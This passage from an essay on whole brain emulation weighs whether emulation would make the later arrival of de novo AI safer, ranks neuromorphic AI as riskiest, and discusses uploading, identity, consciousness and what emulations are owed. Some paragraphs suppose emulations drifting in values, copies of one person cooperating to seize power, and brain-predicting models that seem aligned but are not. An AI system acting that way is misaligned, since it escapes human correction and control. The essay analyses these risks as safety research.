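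Hanson hedges this forecast. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes him as expecting his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10% if he doesn't assume they do. One important assumption here, as Eth notes, is that emulation arrives long before de novo AI, giving copies time to become cheaper than human workers and the economy time to settle.

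Eth uses Hanson's picture to ask how well such a society would manage the later move to de novo AI. Employers would tend to choose copies that were smart, patient and careful, and there is weaker evidence that these copies would also be law-abiding and good at preparing for disasters. Those traits would help in handling a dangerous technology. But employers would be selecting for profit, and within a few years their choices would probably outweigh any early public debate about whom to copy or effort to upload the most ethical candidates. Fiercer competition could also lead companies to treat safety work as a luxury.

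### Whether emulation would last

The most serious objection to the safety argument comes from its supporters. Salamon said that emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design an advanced AI, emulated researchers can do it faster, so emulation leads to de novo AI unless somebody stops the research. She thought the present situation was also unstable and could end in human extinction, totalitarianism, or an intelligence explosion, whether controlled or uncontrolled. She claimed only that emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

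Bostrom, Sandberg's co-author on the 2008 roadmap, is more doubtful. According to Eth, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* leans towards building de novo AI first. De novo AI would eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so people would have to face its dangers sooner or later. Developing emulation first would mean two dangerous transitions instead of one.

Whether two transitions are riskier than one depends on how much the first reduces the risk of the second. Let d be the chance of catastrophe if ordinary humans build de novo superintelligence, e the chance that emulation itself ends in catastrophe, and d′ the chance of catastrophe when emulations build the de novo system. The total risk of the emulation route is 1 − (1 − e)(1 − d′). With invented values of 30% for d, 5% for e and 10% for d′, the total is 14.5%, less than half the risk of going straight to de novo AI. If d′ were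 instead 28%, the total would be almost 32%, and Bostrom's preference would be right.

Eth argues that emulation would greatly reduce the risk. Emulations could think faster than biological humans and could give an AI far more feedback while it was learning human values. He reasons that if a skilled team of emulations could not build a safe de novo AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed. This argument is persuasive if the emulations stay careful and keep their original values, but they might not.

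Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". She thinks the brain resembles badly organised computer code, so nobody could improve it neatly, but researchers could try many variations and copy whichever worked best. Selecting for intelligence or hard work in this way could change a mind's values without anyone noticing, because performance is much easier to measure than decency. Eth replies that emulations would not want to become people they disapproved of, so they would modify themselves cautiously. However, cautious emulations might fall behind if they had to compete with others.

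Saved copies are one defence against drift, since an emulation could go back to an earlier version of itself. But a dictator could use the same technique to keep a workforce permanently loyal. Salamon pointed out that copies of a single person could also cooperate closely enough to take power. Even well-meant control raises a moral problem. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) examines how making AI systems safe, including emulations, can conflict with treating them well.

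### The risk of getting neuromorphic AI first

Researchers trying to emulate a brain might work out how it learns before they could copy a whole one. An AI company could then use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI, which Eth, agreeing with Bostrom, considers the most dangerous of the three main paths.

| Path | What its builders mainly need | Where its values would come from | Eth's view of its safety |
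|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | AI research and computing power | Design or training | In between |
| Neuromorphic AI | A conceptual understanding of the brain, and computing power | Design or training, in a messier system | Least safe |
| Whole brain emulation | Detailed knowledge of neurons, and more computing power | The person copied | Safest |

Eth explains the ranking with a J-shaped curve. As an AI becomes more like a brain, it gets messier, and its builders find it harder to give it the values they want. Safety rises steeply only when the likeness is very close, because the system then contains human values of its own. The most dangerous systems are therefore those partway to emulation. Eth disagrees with Bostrom about the other two paths and prefers emulation to de novo AI.

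In an example with invented numbers, neuromorphic AI carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and a large research programme is certain to produce either emulation or neuromorphic AI before de novo AI arrives. The programme would reduce the overall risk only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI first was below about 44%. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance. Salamon said she was least sure whether emulation could come first, because faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons would all speed up brain-like AI as well.

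Researchers could try to advance only the tools that help emulation more than they help neuromorphic AI. Eth recommends nanoscale probes that could record activity inside living brain tissue, because he thinks emulation is unlikely without them, while neuromorphic AI could be built with less detail. But such probes would also teach neuroscientists how the brain works, and Eth himself lists them as a help to neuromorphic AI. Better scanning of dead tissue may be a safer investment, since a wiring diagram alone reveals less about how a brain learns, though scanning alone cannot produce a working emulation.

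If researchers use machine learning to fill gaps in an incomplete brain model, another danger is that the model might produce the right behaviour without working as a brain does. Participants in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discussed training an AI to predict brain activity as language models predict text, and one worried that the result would be powerful but not necessarily aligned with human values. Another distinguished human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which seem human but work differently inside. Researchers could test for this difference by checking whether a model's responses have the same internal causes as those of living tissue. Until they had done that, the main argument for emulation's safety would not apply to the model.

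### The race in late 2026

Emulation is a long way behind, since even Schons's optimistic date for a human brain model is the late 2040s. The more ambitious plan in the 2023 dialogue aimed for human uploads before 2040 if funding were not a constraint. The participants discussed a price of around $500 billion over 15 years, and nothing on that scale is under way.

People now discuss much earlier dates for superintelligence from de novo AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), Sandberg discussed a scenario in which it arrives in 2030. His conversation with Bach on Ford's channel in March 2026 has a section headed "10 years to the singularity?", which would mean about 2036. Neither date is necessarily Sandberg's own prediction, but even the later one is about a decade before Schons's. Emulation would arrive first only if progress in de novo AI stalled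 for many years, and it shows no sign of doing so.

Salamon suggested that a partly controlled AI might help produce emulations, which would then help design a more advanced AI. According to the 2023 dialogue, the hardest parts to automate are building equipment, running experiments and working out what a model is missing. If that work still took a year or more, as the 2026 essay on emulation and AI estimates, developers would have to hold back more powerful systems for at least that long. Such a pause is conceivable, but the developers would have to agree to it before they knew whether the emulation would work.

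Some researchers hope to benefit from something short of a full emulation. In May 2024 Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies, brought 60 specialists to Berkeley for a workshop, co-chaired by Sandberg, on using emulation and related techniques to align AI. Some favoured high-fidelity models. Others preferred cheaper, low-fidelity models that borrow from brain mapping and animal research, or wanted to build what scientists know about empathy directly into AI. The cheaper options are more likely to be ready in time, but a loose copy of a brain is at the most dangerous point on Eth's curve. These options would need their own safety case, because they wouldn't include a whole human mind.

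If de novo superintelligence came first and went well, people would no longer need emulation for safety, though they might still want it for backup copies or longer lives. Koene's hope of keeping up with AI would be harder to fulfil. An emulated person could run faster and make copies, but Eth expects the brain's structure to limit how far anyone could improve it, a limit de novo AI would not have. Anyone determined to keep up would have to replace more and more of the brain's original design, and would gradually lose the human values that made emulation seem safe.

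## Whether an upload is the same person, and what it would be owed

People who hope to live longer by uploading need the upload to be them, not just someone with their memories. Ford discussed this with Wiley in September 2016, in an interview about Wiley's video *Voyages of the Ship of Theseus*. The title comes from an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced all its planks, one at a time. Wiley says the video explores identity through many variations on that puzzle. Ford also discussed the subject in his undated talk with Wiley, which he introduced with the abstract of a paper by Wiley and Koene.

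The answer matters most to people considering the kind of preservation Hayworth described to Ford, because they would almost certainly be relying on scan-and-copy.

### Wiley's series of cases

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue against the common view that gradual replacement would preserve a person, while scan-and-copy would kill the person and create someone else. People who hold this view often grant that both procedures could work perfectly. Wiley and Koene therefore assume that both produce networks of artificial neurons that are identical down to the last atom, and look for a step at which identity could be lost.

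One end of their series is slow replacement, in which a tiny device settles next to each neuron, learns its behaviour and takes over its job. Even if surgeons spread the work over 100 days, they would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second. To finish in one day, they would have to replace a million a second. If a person survives the 100-day version, it is hard to see why the one-day version, or one that takes a few seconds, should kill them. In the extreme case, somebody throws a switch and all the devices take over at once.

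Anyone who thinks that a person survives the slow version but not the instant one has to explain what happens at speeds in between. If there were a sharp cutoff, working very slightly faster would kill the patient, even though the resulting brain would be the same. If the change were gradual, some speeds would produce a brain that is, say, 30% the original person and 70% a new one, and Wiley and Koene can't see what it would mean to create 70% of a person.

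The last step is to build the new brain further away. Even with replacement in place, each device would sit 10 to 100 micrometres from its neuron. Over 86 billion neurons, these distances add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. Wiley and Koene ask why a few metres across a room should matter to someone who has already accepted that. The total is more striking than persuasive, because many tiny moves are not the same as one long one. Their better point is that nobody can name a distance at which the person would stop surviving. If distance doesn't matter, instant replacement is equivalent to scan-and-copy.

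The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, whom the paper quotes, object that a person would have to jump from brain to computer without crossing the space between. Wiley and Koene reply that minds have no location. They think a brain carries a mind roughly as a printed volume carries a novel, so nothing has to travel. They also deny that their series is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which someone removes grains of sand one by one and can't say when the pile stops being a heap. Everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, but people dispute whether gradual replacement differs from scan-and-copy.

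If the argument works, either both procedures preserve the person or neither does. A reader who is sure that scan-and-copy kills could accept every step and conclude that gradual replacement kills too. Wiley and Koene favour the view that both preserve the person, partly because people treat many recordings of a song as one song. A pessimist would answer that a person is more like a particular record than like the song.

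The argument also depends heavily on the assumption of identical results. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not save him. Two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing, so whether an upload is the same person might depend on how it came into being. Wiley and Koene reply that nobody could detect such a dependence, and that the simpler theory omits it. But people do care about history even when the results are alike, as when they prefer an original painting to a perfect copy.

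### Continuity and the surviving original

Chalmers distinguishes three kinds of uploading. He calls the usual form of scan-and-copy "destructive uploading" and gradual replacement "gradual uploading". In "nondestructive uploading", a scanner would record the brain and leave it alive, though he sees no technology for this in the near future.

Chalmers's case for gradual uploading rests on continuity. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of a man called Dave's brain each month for 100 months, and Dave remains conscious during every replacement. If no single replacement interrupts his stream of consciousness, the whole series doesn't either, and Chalmers considers an unbroken stream extremely strong grounds for saying that Dave is still there. He then speeds the process up, much as Wiley and Koene do, but he is less sure about the final step to instant replacement. He thinks a pessimist's best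 reply is that gradual replacement passes Dave's identity on through the partly artificial brains that do his thinking along the way, while instant replacement has no such intermediate brains.

The dividing line in this reply is less arbitrary than a particular speed or distance, but it doesn't avoid the problem entirely. If surgeons replaced the two halves of Dave's brain a thousandth of a second apart, the intermediate brain would exist too briefly to have a thought, and it would be odd if his life depended on that.

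Surgery provides some evidence that a person can survive an interruption in brain activity. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) describes an operation for aneurysms in which surgeons cool the brain to 10 °C and stop its blood flow for up to an hour. Neurons stop signalling, yet patients have gone on to live normal lives. But they wake up with the same brain, so the operation doesn't show that anyone could survive a change of brain.

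Chalmers uses nondestructive uploading to argue for the opposite conclusion. If a scanner records Dave harmlessly and a computer runs the result, the original seems to have the better claim to Dave's house and friends, so it is natural to say that he is Dave and the upload is not. If the upload is not Dave while the original is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could make it Dave.

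One answer is that Dave survives as whatever later being is most closely connected to him. That would be the upload only if the original were gone, so his survival would depend on what happened to somebody else. Chalmers, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, prefers to treat the case as a split, in which Dave survives as both beings without being strictly identical to either. Wiley and Koene recommend a similar model, and add that gradual replacement could in principle leave the original brain intact too. They point out that people already accept survival without full identity. An 80-year-old may share no memories with the child they once were, but nobody thinks the child died.

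The splitting model offers limited comfort to a dying patient, because if the scan left her alive, one of her two successors would still be dying after the other woke up in a computer.

Philosophers disagree about these questions. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that the traveller dies.

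| View of what makes someone the same person | Philosophers who favoured it | Of these, said the traveller survives | Of these, said the traveller dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Survival of the brain or organism | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| A further fact beyond body and psychology | 12% | 33% | 47% |

Support for uploading would probably be lower, because it also replaces living tissue with something else. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before destructive uploading. He considers gradual uploading the safest method and is reasonably confident that he would survive it.

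Koene told another podcast host in December 2011 that he had long been undecided about continuity, but that the philosopher Max More's dissertation had persuaded him that disruption during the procedure might matter. His later paper with Wiley doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it sets aside any damage a procedure might do and any practical reason to prefer one procedure over another, such as the step-by-step checking that Koene favours.

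### Hayworth's argument from memory

Hayworth thinks the worry about copies comes from a mistake about what a self is. He distinguishes the "POVself", a person's experience of the present moment, from the "MEMself", a lifetime's store of memories, skills and habits of perception. He argues that present experience contains very little and that other people share most of it. His own happiness, for example, feels more like a friend's happiness than like his own sadness.

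People also can't reliably tell from their present experience what they have lost. A hiker who lost the ability to understand speech in a stroke might not notice until somebody spoke. Brain damage destroyed Clive Wearing's memories of past events and left him unable to form new ones. He could still play the piano normally, but he filled notebooks with claims that he had just become conscious for the first time. Hayworth concludes that the MEMself is what makes each person unique, so an upload that preserved it would preserve the person. He thinks the constant sense of being oneself is an illusion, like the impression that one's whole field of vision is sharp.

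Hayworth imagines a machine that makes a perfect copy of a man called John. Before the copying, a researcher asks John which of the two Johns he should later jab with a pin, and John says it makes no difference. Afterwards, the John about to be jabbed is frightened and the other is relieved. Hayworth attributes this change of mind to evolution, which has made people attached to a single body. But the frightened John may be right that he will feel the pin and the other won't, even though they share almost all their memories.

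Hayworth also concedes that science provides only facts, and that people must decide for themselves what to count as their true self. His claim that uploading would cure death therefore depends on a choice that some well-informed people will not make.

### Whether an emulation would be conscious

An upload with all of Dave's memories would be of little use to him if it had no experiences. Biological theorists of consciousness think only living things can be conscious, while functionalists think the right causal organisation is enough. Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

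For his main argument, Chalmers returns to gradual replacement. If every artificial part does exactly what the old neuron did, Dave will behave as he always has and go on saying that he is conscious. If his consciousness nevertheless disappears, it might vanish when surgeons replace one particular neuron, or it might fade, so that at some stage Dave sees in black and white while insisting that he sees colours. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that Dave's consciousness would probably remain throughout.

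Some of Hayworth's cases make the fading option less strange. Damage to the right side of the brain can remove a patient's awareness of everything on the left, often without the patient noticing. But the damage changes how these patients behave, while Dave's behavior would stay the same. Chalmers's argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does.

A familiar objection is that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers replies that wetness depends on more than organisation, while computing depends only on organisation, so a simulated computer really is a computer. If his replacement argument is right, consciousness also depends only on organisation.

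The 2026 conversation between Sandberg and Bach is the clearest record of Ford's interest in these questions. Ford's description opens by asking whether minds are "just processes". The headings reposted by Lifeboat Foundation show that the first part covers the idea that a mind is an organised process with a real boundary, kept going over time by feedback and control. One heading contrasts processes with states and mentions tables, probably a reference to an old thought experiment about a giant table that lists a response to every situation and so gives the right answers without thinking. An emulation would differ from such a table because it has to reproduce the brain's internal steps. If minds are processes, a scan stored on a disk would be only a state, and there would be no mind until somebody ran it.

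About six minutes in, the conversation turns to epiphenomenalism, the view that brains produce consciousness but consciousness has no effects. According to the heading, this view is self-undermining, and taking causation seriously favours functionalism. The usual argument is that if experiences had no effects, they could not cause anyone to talk about them, so people's reports of being conscious would not be evidence that they are. Only the video shows whether Sandberg or Bach made this argument.

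The usual argument is a good reason to think that consciousness has effects, but a weaker reason to accept functionalism. A biological theorist can agree that consciousness has effects and still insist that only living tissue produces it. Functionalism may also face the same difficulty as epiphenomenalism. *Chris Percy*, PRISM's notes to an interview with a consciousness researcher, links the two through what philosophers call causal exclusion. If physical events in the neurons are enough to make an arm move, the functional pattern they form seems to have no causal role of its own. The notes also describe expert agreement on computational functionalism, the version that emulation most needs, as weaker than people commonly assume.

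In *Can Computers Think*, the philosopher John Searle attacked the idea that a mind is just a program. He pointed out that, if this were true, a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind as long as it ran the right program. Functionalists can accept this, strange as it sounds, because the example shows how widely their view applies but doesn't refute it.

Copies raise a more technical problem. In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Alexander Pruss imagines a universe that contains only two minds, which are perfect duplicates. If he pairs every part of one with the matching part of the other, the pairs form a third system with the same organisation. Functionalism then seems to imply that there are three minds. Running two identical emulations in step would raise the same puzzle. The boundary mentioned in the Sandberg and Bach headings suggests a possible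 answer, because the two members of each pair have no effect on each other.

Wang (2026), a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, rejects uploading whether or not the upload is conscious. He argues that copying a structure can't sustain consciousness, because consciousness depends too much on its particular physical conditions. In his view, an unconscious upload would be pointless, and a conscious one would have its own consciousness instead of the original person's. A functionalist could accept that last claim, which is close to Chalmers's point about his twin.

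### What emulated animals and people would be owed

Emulated animals, consent, ownership and access don't appear in the headings or descriptions of Ford's interviews. The closest topic is in the Sandberg and Bach conversation, which has a heading about whether an AI needs sentience to be morally motivated, but that is mainly a question about how machines would treat others.

Ford may have filmed Sandberg on the ethics of emulation much earlier. *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, a forum post about a conference in Oxford, lists a recording of Sandberg's talk "Ethics and Impact of Brain Emulations". A commenter thanks someone called Adam for his work on the videos and mentions more interviews on Adam's YouTube page. This Adam is probably Ford, who filmed Hanson in Oxford one December.

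Researchers would emulate animals before people, so they would have to decide how to treat a virtual mouse without knowing whether it could suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy. As BioEdge explains it, researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. If an experiment would be too painful for a real mouse, it may be too painful for a virtual one. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), the notice for one of Sandberg's talks, recommends this caution because nobody can know whether the emulation suffers. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Sandberg also suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers.

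This precaution hardly limits research when painkillers don't interfere with the experiment, but it limits research a lot when pain is the thing being studied. It also gives a virtual animal no more protection than a real one, so fruit flies, which researchers are likely to emulate first, would get very little.

Death is harder to judge by analogy. BioEdge asks whether an emulated animal has really died if identical copies remain, and whether it would be disrespectful to keep deleting copies. Deleting one of two identical copies may destroy little of value, but the loss grows as their experiences diverge.

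In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose using tests of function to decide how much detail an emulation needs. Such tests could reveal that an emulation is damaged, but unless functionalism is true, they could not show that an emulation has experiences.

The first human subjects would have to consent under unusual uncertainty. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, which quotes Sandberg, compares destructive uploading to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Doctors could explain the technical risks to a volunteer, but they couldn't say whether even a perfect result would count as survival.

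Sandberg also warns that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, which researchers would have a duty to look after. Researchers might not be allowed to switch one off, and it is unclear whether they could store it while they tried to make a better version. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who doubts that anyone could create human emulations without seriously crossing ethical boundaries.

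The volunteer's consent might not cover what researchers do to the emulation. In Hayworth's story, John agrees to the experiment before the machine copies him, but the John who faces the pin feels differently. An emulation could also refuse a test that the original person had accepted.

Ownership would be difficult to settle even if uploading worked. Sandberg asks whether copies would begin with equal shares of the original's property, and whether inactive backups would get a share. If shares were equal, and someone with $1 million made nine copies, the original and each copy would have $100,000. The splitting model makes the problem worse, because under it every successor has an equal claim to be the original's continuation. If the original keeps everything, a copy could wake up with the original's memories but no money to pay for the computer it runs on.

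Copying could also distort politics. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom stress in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can reproduce quickly and exactly when hardware is available. If every copy had the full moral claims of a person, whoever owned the most hardware could create the most claimants. Denying copies those claims would leave them at their owners' mercy. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that protecting vulnerable emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. This seems right, since even a considerate owner could go bankrupt or sell the computer.

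Money already affects who might be uploaded. Chalmers notes that people with enough savings or suitable insurance can arrange to have their brains preserved. For everyone else he considers reconstruction, in which a superintelligent AI would build an upload from medical scans, videos, writings and other people's testimony. He doubts that future societies would want to reconstruct all the billions who have lived. Those who left detailed records would have the best chance, whether or not they had agreed to be reconstructed.
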